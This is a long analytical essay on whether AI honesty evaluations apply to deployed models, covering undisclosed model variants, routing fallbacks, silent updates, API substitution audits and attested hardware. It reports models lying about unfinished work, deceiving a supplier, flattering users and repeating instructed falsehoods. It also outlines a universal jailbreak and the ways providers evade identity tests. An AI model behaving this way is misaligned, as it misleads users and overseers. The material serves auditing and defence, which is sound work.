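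Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation on LMArena, and said so in the fine print of its documentation. When The Verge asked about it, Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls the answer somewhat evasive, but notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled the entry as experimental. However, Meta did not tell readers that the ranking didn't apply to the model they could download.

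LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results for review and tightened its rules. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

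The votes were genuine, and the ranking was accurate for the model people voted on. On Moran's account of testimony, Meta had taken responsibility for a claim about an experimental version, but many readers thought the claim was about Maverick.

LMArena measures what people like, not honesty, but tuning a model to win votes may teach it to tell people what they want to hear. An honesty test of either version of Maverick would therefore have been a poor guide to the other. Users discovered the difference quickly because Meta had published the released model's weights, so anyone could run it. With a closed model, they would have had to infer the switch from statistical patterns in its answers.

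### What the UK institute could not check in GPT-5.5

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added filters meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which blocks answers it rates as too risky. How much help an attacker can get therefore depends on both the filters and the model's training to refuse.

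The UK AI Security Institute tested these safeguards before the release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that works for many different requests. It took experts six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but because of what it calls a configuration issue in the version it provided, the institute could not verify that the final configuration worked.

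Other outside experts did test the final configuration, and OpenAI says it blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from their campaigns. This is useful evidence about attacks those experts had already found, but it doesn't show how long a team as good as the institute's would need to find a new one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough, though it accepted that they might be robust.

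If OpenAI's updates worked, the institute's unfavourable finding makes the released safeguards look weaker than they are. Someone who heard only that the institute had tested the safeguards before release would probably make the opposite mistake and assume they had passed.

Some of the honesty results in the same card also come from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, rather than from the released model. Apollo Research tested what OpenAI calls a representative checkpoint of the final model. The checkpoint lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. The card doesn't say how the checkpoint differed from the model that users got. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology, found that the checkpoints it used differed slightly from the released model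 and planned to repeat its tests on the released version.

Apollo's finding probably applies to the released model too, because a slight difference between the two versions is unlikely to remove a fault that appears in 29 per cent of samples. A report that a model never lied would be weaker evidence about the released version, because a small change in training might introduce a rare fault.

### What Claude Fable 5's users were told

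Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, so that another model would sometimes answer in its place. Classifiers screened each request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry topics, and for attempts to copy Fable by training another model on its answers. Fable did not answer flagged requests, and what happened to them depended on how the user had reached the model. Businesses mostly use the API, which lets their own software send requests to Anthropic.

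| How the request arrived | What happened if the classifiers flagged it | How the user could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's web, desktop and phone apps | Claude Opus 4.8 answered | A notice named the model |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 answered | A separate log entry recorded the switch, but the answer's text did not mention it |
| API, standard settings | Nobody answered | The API returned a refusal with a reason |
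| API, with fallback enabled | A designated model such as Opus 4.8 answered | The data returned with the answer recorded the switch |

In the last row, the testimony passes through one more party before it reaches the user. If a firm sells bookkeeping software that uses the API with fallback, Anthropic tells the firm about each switch, but the bookkeeper learns of it only if the software displays it.

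At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's further claim that in the remaining sessions, Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the version without these safeguards. We can infer little about any particular user from this average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable misreports its work in 2 per cent of jobs and Opus 4.8 in 6 per cent. A user with 5 per cent of jobs going to Opus would get false reports in 2.2 per cent of all jobs. A biology laboratory with half its jobs going to Opus would get them in 4 per cent.

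The replacement could just as well be the more honest model. Andon Labs ran its simulated vending-machine business with Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted lower prices. Andon considered this a partial regression from Opus 4.8. None of Andon's runs triggered a fallback, so the result applies only to Fable's underlying model.

Anthropic's main honesty results also describe the underlying model, because the company ran its alignment assessment on Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges that the results do not capture Fable's extra safeguards or the switching between models. It partly filled this gap with about 440 shorter investigations of Fable with the safeguards on. Over half of those conversations fell back to Opus 4.8 because the investigators were deliberately seeking help with misuse. The investigations did not repeat the main assessment's measures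 of how often the model misleads users without being instructed to.

### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Anthropic treated a fourth subject differently. If someone asked for help building frontier language models, Fable would still answer, but less effectively. In the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". It listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small set of its weights. It estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

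The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers objected to the policy within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests on this subject would now go to Opus 4.8 and users would be notified, as with the other subjects.

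Anthropic, quoted in a second post by Willison (2026), said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find ways round it, so it needs longer to make one robust. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms. The explanation is plausible, and a company that wanted to deceive its customers would be unlikely to have described the method in its system card.

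But users who knew about the policy still couldn't tell which answers it had affected. A researcher who got a poor answer about training infrastructure couldn't know whether it was the best Fable could produce. Good-looking answers on the subject were open to the same doubt, including the great majority that Anthropic had left alone. A hidden change to 0.03 per cent of traffic could therefore reduce the value of many more answers than it altered.

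Such changes may also affect more than the skill they target. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of this safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. The launched version did not produce the apparent distress that accompanied those failures, but Anthropic's honesty results don't cover a model altered in this way.

### How evaluators scored Opus's answers

Outside evaluators had to decide whose work they were grading. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how four organisations handled the flagged questions.

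| Evaluator | Treatment of flagged questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable's score | First place with 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, with fallback on about 8% of tasks |
| Vals AI | Published one score with Opus 4.8's answers and another with every refusal as a failure | 93.18% and 55.56% on a set of graduate-level science questions |
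| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks that Fable completed alone | Passed 22.8% of those tasks, and 17.6% of the tasks that went to Opus 4.8 |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Did not run its verified tests | No score |

The ARC Prize Foundation held back from testing Fable for another reason. Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions. The safeguards and the rules around them thus affected both whether anyone tested the model and what a test measured.

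Vals AI's two science scores would place the same product second or 94th. Both scores are correct, but the higher one is closer to what a scientist would have experienced in Anthropic's apps, and the lower one to what a scientist would have experienced using the API on its standard settings. The difference was small on Vals AI's overall index, which covers many subjects that don't trigger the classifiers. Fable scored 75.14 per cent there with Opus's help and 74.92 per cent without it.

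Anthropic's own results also blend models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent, Fable 84.3 per cent and Opus 4.8 82.7 per cent. Fable had fallen back to Opus in 20.9 per cent of its trials. Anthropic disclosed this beside the score, so readers could see that Opus had contributed to it.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* concludes that a score without the classifiers describes a model the public can't use, while a score with them describes a system that Anthropic can change at any time by adjusting the classifiers. The first claim seems too strong when applied to honesty. A bookkeeper whose requests are almost never flagged does use the underlying model, so its honesty results are the relevant ones for her.

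Refusals are harder to score in an honesty test than in a test of ability. A model that declines to answer and gives the true reason hasn't lied, but it also hasn't shown that it would have told the truth. Suppose a model answers 60 questions truthfully, lies on 10 and refuses 30. Its honesty rate is 60 per cent if refusals count as failures, 86 per cent if they are left out, and 90 per cent if they count as honest. If a fallback model answers the 30 refused questions and lies on three of them, the combined rate is 87 per cent. A reader can't tell from the percentage alone how refusals were counted or whether another model answered, so an evaluator has to publish the number of refusals and fallbacks beside it.

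Later practice has improved in one respect. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report on a newer model, attributes Fable's score on the Artificial Analysis index to Fable 5 "with fallback", so someone who sees only the ranking can learn that a second model may have contributed.

### Updates under an unchanged name

Even if an auditor tests exactly what users receive, the results can be out of date a week later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then available in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

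Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and a limited user trial, according to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*. Some expert testers said the model "felt slightly off", but the company gave their impressions too little weight. The update included a new training signal based on users' feedback, which probably made the flattery worse. That supports the worry about Maverick, since a model that learns from people's approval may learn to seek it by being less candid.

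In another post, Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. Because the name on the screen did not change, an honesty result for "GPT-4o" meant little without a date. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 similarly notes that its comparison figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch.

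A developer can also change a model's behaviour without altering its weights. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model's final responses to 100 words and its remarks between steps to 25. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in quality. Broader tests later found a 3 per cent drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

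Those tests measured quality, and InfoQ does not report any effect on honesty. But a length limit could plausibly affect honesty too. If a model has opened only 25 of 40 invoices, its report needs a sentence disclosing that, and the model may omit the sentence to keep the whole report within 100 words.

Sometimes the tested model is unavailable. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on 12 June, three days after launch, because of new US export controls. It restored access on 1 July. Until then, people who relied on Fable 5 had to do without it or use a model with a different record for honesty.

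### What counts as the same model

These cases suggest a list of what has to match between a test and actual use before a claim about a model's honesty in the test also applies to the answers users get.

| What has to match | How it can differ | How that could affect honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains another version under the same name | New training may reward flattery or false claims of success |
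| Numerical precision | The company running the model rounds its weights to save memory | Rounding changes some answers, and a test of the unrounded model won't show which |
| System prompt | Each business writes its own | The prompt may request a false claim, or leave no room for an admission |
| Tools | A tool that worked in the test is missing or broken in use | The model may report a check that it could not make |
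| Filters | A filter blocks an answer or weakens it | The user may take a weakened answer for the model's best effort |
| Routing | Another model answers some requests | The other model may lie more often, or less |
| Date | The developer has changed any of the above since the test | The result may have expired without anyone saying so |

Test results may not apply to a deployed model even when the weights match, because behavior also depends on the prompt. In the UK institute's simulated hacking challenge, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets about 30 times as often under vague instructions as under explicit ones. Anthropic largely dealt with Mythos 5's weaker handling of conversations about self-harm by changing the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai. A business that uses the model through the API with its own prompt doesn't automatically get that fix.

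Requiring an exact match in every row would be too strict, because developers adjust filters and prompts so often that most assurances would quickly lapse. How close the match has to be depends on the claim and the user. The bookkeeper wants to know whether the model reports truthfully on its work with files, so the system prompt and tools matter a great deal to her, while a biology filter hardly matters. A biologist has to pay much more attention to filters and routing.

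The worked example was also too pessimistic in assuming that, if another model answered, the bookkeeper knew nothing about it and had to return to a belief of 0.5. Opus 4.8 has its own system card, and an updated GPT-4o shares most of its training with the previous version. Evidence about the version an auditor tested is usually also evidence about the next version, though weaker. A cheaper model that a reseller has secretly substituted is closer to the unknown model in the example.

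OpenAI sensibly handles the small difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with more computation for each answer. It treats most of GPT-5.5's safety results as good evidence about Pro, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computation could matter. Readers may disagree with a particular judgement, but they know which model OpenAI tested and that it made a judgement about whether the results apply to Pro.

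Developers could do the same for changes after release. They could publish each honesty result with the date of the test and the system prompt, tools and filters used, and state in advance which changes would make them repeat it. Those changes should clearly include a new training run, and the GPT-4o episode suggests they should also include updates to an existing model. The Claude Code episode is a reason to include changes to the system prompt, even if the change only asks the model to be brief.

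## Testing from outside which model an API is serving

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed somewhere that users might get a different model from the one tested. But many users get access through another company, which may prefer to disclose nothing. Some companies rent out access to open-weight models such as Llama, and resellers sell access to closed ones such as Claude. The customer sends a request that names a model and gets text back. A dishonest provider can use a cheaper model under the advertised name and keep the difference in cost, a practice called model substitution. It can also serve a quantised copy, with weights rounded to fewer digits to save memory. In either case, a firm that chose the model because of its system card may be using a different model or version from the one the card describes.

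Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable, because its system prompt can change the answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told three models in their system prompts that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often. An honest provider would fail a word-for-word comparison of answers, because models normally choose their words partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

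### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats identifying the model behind an API as a standard statistical problem. The user sends the same prompts, several times each, to the API and to a reference copy of the model, such as one running on the weights that Meta published. The user then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same pattern of how often each answer occurs.

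To measure how far apart the two sets are, Gao and colleagues estimate the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or squared MMD:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

x and x′ are two answers from the reference model to the same prompt, y and y′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over all such pairs. The kernel, k, scores how alike two answers are. The first two terms measure how alike answers from the same source are, and the last measures how alike answers from different sources are. If the sources are the same model, the three averages are equal and the total is zero.

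The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "The invoice was paid" and "The invoice is paid" score 3. A test whose kernel gave credit only to identical answers would need many more samples, because two answers of fifty tokens are almost never identical.

Suppose the prompt asks whether an invoice is overdue and allows only "yes" or "no", and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. The reference model answers yes, yes, yes, no. The service answers yes, no, no, no. Within each set, three of the six pairs match, so k averages 0.5. Across the two sets, six of the 16 pairs match, so k averages 0.375. The estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

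A permutation test shows whether 0.25 is surprisingly large. If both sources are the same model, it doesn't matter which source gave which answer, so the user can pool all eight answers, split them into two groups of four in every possible way, and calculate the estimate for each split.

| "Yes" answers in the first group | Ways to divide the answers | Estimated squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
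| 3 or 1 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 36 | −0.33 |

An estimate from a small sample can be negative even though the true value can't. Of the 70 divisions, 34 give 0.25 or more, so the p-value is 34/70, or 0.49. A difference this large would arise by chance about half the time, so the user has no grounds for suspicion. With twelve answers from each source in the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

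### Eleven of 31 Llama services

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, by quantising them or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). They prompted the models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three-quarters of the time.

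The test had less power when the researchers compared characters instead of tokens, which users often have to do because many services return only text. It still detected every swap for a model from outside the Llama family, and about three-quarters of the swaps between closely related Llama models. But it detected a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights rounded to 8 bits only 7 per cent of the time.

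In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each one provider's version of one of four Llama models. Eleven failed, meaning their answers differed from those of Meta's weights. These included all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's four, while every endpoint from Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

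A provider could fail the test without cheating, because a faulty setting or an undisclosed way of saving computing power could have the same effect. Liang also co-founded Together AI, which did well on the test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider learned of the results before publication. Readers need to rely on that assurance less than in most of the cases so far, because the researchers released their code and a million model answers. Anyone could run the same test on the same services, and even the most expensive audit cost less than a dollar.

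### Hiding the test among ordinary questions

A provider that can recognise an audit can send the auditor's queries to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheap one. Ten requests to continue the same odd scrap of Wikipedia text are easy to recognise. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending each prompt to the service only once and taking the prompts from real users' conversations with ChatGPT.

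For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the service and generates 100 more on their own computer with a copy of the genuine model. The auditor then scores all 101 answers by how predictable their words are to the genuine model, and finds where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 prompts the ranks should spread evenly from bottom to top. If they bunch together, the service is probably running something else.

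Zhu and colleagues measured how often the rank test succeeded as the share of substituted answers rose from none to all, then averaged the success rate over that range. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the average was between 39 and 64 per cent, higher than for Gao and colleagues' test with the same number of queries. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions of two of the models. Both did much better when the researchers added a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, and the rank test averaged at least 86 per cent.

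When Zhu and colleagues tried both tests on live services, Gao and colleagues' test rejected one company's version of Mistral 7B every time, while the rank test seldom did. The company's software left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the rejection rate of Gao and colleagues' test fell to 21 per cent. An auditor who had published the first result would have accused the company of changing the model because of a missing space.

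The rank test needs a copy of the genuine model on the auditor's computer, so it works only for open-weight models. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tried it against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

### Fingerprints for models nobody can download

Two methods from 2026 use the developer's own API as the reference instead of the model's weights, so a customer can check whether a reseller's "Claude" matches the one Anthropic serves.

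*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tells models apart by how badly they choose at random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all thirty times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner put ten such requests to 165 models in four languages, asking for numbers, colours, animals and so on. The pattern of one-word answers serves as a model's fingerprint.

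With the full set of requests, the test has an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent, meaning that at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, it wrongly rejects 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepts the same share of impostors. About 120 one-word answers are enough to bring the rate below 11 per cent, and the whole survey cost $34.44. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the fingerprints differed more than those of some entirely different models. The method excludes models that always reason before answering, because hidden reasoning steps also affect their answers.

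An even easier clue to obtain is the number of tokens a service reports for a given prompt, which depends on how the model divides text. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, found that matching counts indicate shared text-processing software but can't show on their own which family a model belongs to.

In *KBF* (short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting), Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) fingerprint models by their answers to questions about obscure facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a silicon compound. Near the limit of its knowledge, a model tends to give the same number each time, even when the number is wrong, and other models give different ones. The auditor collects questions that the reference model answers consistently, repeats them to measure how often its answers change, and then puts them to the reseller. The auditor flags the reseller's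 endpoint if its answers disagree with the reference model's more often than the reference model's own inconsistency can explain.

The auditor had 681 questions for Claude Opus 4.6, and the model gave inconsistent answers to 4.3 per cent of them. To allow for chance in both rounds of questions, the test flags a reseller when its mismatch rate reaches about 8 per cent.

In trials on 16 models, KBF caught all 155 substitutions that would not have raised a provider's costs. It raised no false alarms in 44 checks across those trials and a later set with 28 models, though that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 8 per cent. It also coped with changes that cause false alarms in other tests. When Fang and colleagues varied the system prompt, the randomness setting and the background documents on five models, KBF raised no false alarms in 30 checks, while Gao and colleagues' test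 raised 29.

### What the resellers were selling

Fang and colleagues then audited reseller platforms, whose names they withheld. On six platforms, they flagged 7 of 28 combinations of platform and model. (An earlier version of the paper counted 7 of 27.)

| Model advertised | Mismatches when the reference was retested | Highest mismatch rate at a reseller | Resellers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3% | 47.9% | 4 of 5 |
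| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 43.8% | 2 of 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.6% | 17.4% | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 5.7% | 0 of 3 |

Two of the Opus flags, at 8.2 and 9.0 per cent, were close to the threshold and could be false alarms. The other five are hard to explain by chance. The prices suggest that resellers may be substituting cheaper models to save money. Six of the seven flags were on the two Claude models, which were the most expensive in the table and so offered the largest savings. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and Fang and colleagues flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on only one.

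A flag shows that an API's answers are inconsistent with the reference, but it doesn't reveal the cause. Still, a reseller whose cheap "Opus" disagrees with Anthropic's on nearly half the questions is very unlikely to be passing every request to the real model.

The same-model probability of 0.9 in the bookkeeper's example was invented, but we can compare it with the results of these audits. Gao and colleagues flagged 35 per cent of cases, and Fang and colleagues flagged 25 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a typical customer gets the wrong model, because the researchers didn't choose the services at random and some flags have innocent causes. But for someone buying from an unfamiliar reseller, 0.75 is a more sensible starting point than 0.9.

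With that figure and a favourable honesty report on the advertised model, the bookkeeper puts the probability that the answering model is honest at 0.64. If the firm then runs an identity test with Bruckner's error rate, a match raises her estimate to 0.68, close to the 0.69 that the report would justify if she were certain the advertised model was answering. A mismatch lowers it to 0.54, little higher than it would be with no report. The test is therefore most useful for finding out that an honesty report doesn't apply.

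### How a dishonest provider could still pass

All of these error rates assume a provider that makes little or no effort to evade the test. Cai and colleagues tested what happens when a provider does try, and concluded that no method based only on a model's text reliably catches a provider determined to cheat.

The simplest way for a provider to evade detection is to substitute a slightly altered version of the model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Ordinary benchmarks were hardly more useful. Llama 3 70B scored 88.4 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems and its 8-bit version scored 87.5 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

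A provider can also mix models. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of a large Llama model's answers with those of its 8-bit version, Gao and colleagues' test detected the mixture about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate at which it would falsely flag an honest provider. The third evasion is to recognise test questions, for instance by keeping a list of well-known benchmark questions, and have the genuine model answer them.

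The newer methods partly address this. KBF caught mixtures 95 per cent of the time once a budget model handled between 15 and 34 per cent of requests, depending on the pair of models, or once a model of similar quality handled between 22 and 55 per cent. A reseller that substitutes another model for one request in twenty would probably escape detection, but it would save very little money. Fang and colleagues advise auditors to avoid recognition by writing new questions for each audit and keeping them private, and auditors can reword Bruckner's requests endlessly. Neither precaution is guaranteed to work against a provider that puts enough effort into spotting auditors.

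Some services also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues found that these reveal much more than text does about which model is being served, though differences in hardware and software also affect them. The provider decides whether to return them, and in March 2025 Anthropic's API did not.

Small substitutions that escape detection may not matter much to most users. If a test can't distinguish hundreds of answers by an 8-bit model from the original's, the typical answer the bookkeeper gets is probably about as honest as before. Her risk comes from unusual answers, which a sample of a few hundred may not include.

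### Why closed models can be watched but not identified

Comparing a reseller's answers with those from Anthropic's API shows whether the reseller is passing on what Anthropic serves, but not whether Anthropic serves the model that Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute examined, because users have no answers from that version to compare. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies, concludes that a customer of a closed model can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones.

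That comparison is still useful because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the reference sample can come from the same service at an earlier date. Someone who had saved a few hundred answers from GPT-4o before 25 April 2025 could have tested whether the model had changed that week, without waiting for OpenAI to say so. But such a test can't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt, and neither change necessarily makes the model less honest. A disclosed arrangement, such as Fable 5's fallback to another model, can also look like a change if more of the questions happen to trigger it than before.

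Auditors could help check whether an API is serving the model they tested. An evaluator that tests a model before release could also record its answers to a few hundred private questions, then put the same questions to the public API after launch and monthly from then on. A mismatch would be a reason to repeat the honesty tests. The evaluator would need to record the original answers under the settings customers get, because auditors often test a version without safety filters or with its reasoning visible. Users would have to trust the evaluator's report of the comparison, as they already trust its report on the model's honesty.

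Even a perfect match would leave some doubt, since a developer could recognise the evaluator's account and treat it differently. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs could give stronger evidence about which model produced an answer, but Zhou and colleagues found that every such method requires the provider's cooperation.

### The same style with different lies

The identity tests compare how models continue encyclopaedia articles, pick numbers or recall boiling points. None of these tasks gives a model much reason to lie, so two versions could match on all of them and still differ in honesty, for example in whether they admit to skipping fifteen invoices.

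Even with relevant questions, rare faults are as hard to catch here as in a sample of real conversations. Even if a lie did turn up, one among 250 answers wouldn't make the two samples statistically different. A fault with a trigger is harder still to find. For example, the AuditBench model that flattered Anthropic's staff could pass an identity test that never mentioned Anthropic.

The choice of kernel can also hide a difference. Suppose a model has to say whether it opened every invoice and then how many it opened. The original answers "yes, all" half the time and "no, some" the other half. The altered version answers "yes, some" and "no, all" equally often, contradicting itself every time. Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel looks at one position at a time, and at each position the two versions use the same words equally often, so the squared MMD is exactly zero, however many answers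 the auditor collects. They acknowledge that a zero doesn't prove two models equal. Other kernels would reveal this difference but need more samples.

Training seldom changes only what the trainer intended. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia articles also changed, and their test detected this more than half the time after a single pass through the training data. An update that made a model less honest might therefore be detectable from its answers to harmless questions. This would show only that the model had changed, so someone would still have to test whether the new version was less honest.

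KBF is less suited to giving that warning because changes to the system prompt don't affect it. This also makes it good at catching resellers, since it raises few false alarms about honest companies that add their own instructions. But when instructed to in its system prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 repeated false claims even though it had the correct information. A reseller could add such a prompt to the genuine model and still pass the identity test, and the bookkeeper would get false statements from the model she had paid for.

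## Proving that the audited model produced an answer: attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

Statistical tests infer from a sample of answers which model is probably giving them. A cooperating provider can offer stronger evidence with a signed record that ties each answer to one exact set of weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that also ties the answer to the result of an audit. The system is designed for a situation in which the developer won't share the weights, the auditor won't share the test questions, and neither trusts the rented computer they use.

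### From the audit to the answer

The design needs a way to identify a model exactly, and a hash function provides one. It turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single weight in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a model's hash without revealing the weights, and anyone who later gets the same hash from a file knows the file contains the same model.

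It also needs a computer that its owner can't tamper with. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the company running the machine can't read or alter. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes with a secret key that can't leave the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compare the hashes with those of software they have inspected.

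An attestable audit uses these tools in six steps:

1. An enclave boots from a published software image, creates an encryption key and attests to both. The developer and the auditor check the attestation before they send anything.
2. The developer sends the weights, and the auditor sends the test questions and the code that scores the answers. Both encrypt their files, so neither sees the other's.
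3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed area that keeps the model and the auditor's code from interfering with the rest of the software.
4. The enclave signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to the score, and publishes it in a public log.
5. When the model goes into service, an enclave fetches that statement, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and stops if the two hashes differ.
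6. A user sends an encrypted prompt. The enclave returns the answer with a signed statement linking the model, its audit score, the prompt and the answer.

If the bookkeeper's firm used such a system, it would not have to trust a reseller about which model had answered. It could also keep the signed statements and show them to a regulator if an answer turned out to be false. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the system would also catch innocent mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

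The signed score also reduces reporting bias, because nobody between the test and the log can turn a failure into a pass. A developer might still run the audit on several versions and mention only the best result, but the log would show the others. This works only if everyone sees the same log. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues explain in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) that a log's operator can show different histories to different readers. To detect this, readers have to compare what they see or rely on independent witnesses. Alternatively, trusted code in an enclave can maintain the log.

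The enclave releases only one overall score, which protects both sides' secrets but limits the kind of audit it can run. A human reading transcripts caught two of the three saboteurs in Anthropic's auditing game. An auditor who received only a signed average would probably have missed those two.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. These enclaves had too little memory for the full model and couldn't use the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run language models, so the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits and used ordinary processors. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language but did not measure honesty.

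| | Enclave on ordinary processors | Ordinary processors without an enclave | GPU without an enclave, unrounded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU and cost about 48 times as much per token, mostly because it ran without a GPU. It was only about 10 per cent slower than ordinary processors without an enclave, but cost roughly twice as much because it required a larger machine. (The paper's introduction gives the enclave's extra cost as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ordinary processors without an enclave.)

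Some GPUs now have their own enclave modes, which have greatly reduced the method's overhead. Zhou and colleagues report that the protection slows most language-model requests by less than 7 per cent on one generation of Nvidia chips, and hardly at all for larger models. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) cite about 20 per cent in *IMMACULATE*. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype that checks both the main processor and the GPU, which adds a single-digit percentage to the hardware's own overhead. Even the highest of these estimates is far below the 48-fold overhead of the 2025 prototype.

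Cheaper hardware only partly removes the problem that rounding causes. For models too large for the audit enclave, the design lets an enclave make a rounded copy and attest that it came from the original. The developer can then have the copy audited and serve the original, but the attestation doesn't show that the two models behave alike. In the prototype, the rounded model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the knowledge test than the unrounded one, though differences in the length of text they could handle may explain part of the gap. Nobody measured whether rounding changed how often the model lied.

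### Weights that arrive after the attestation

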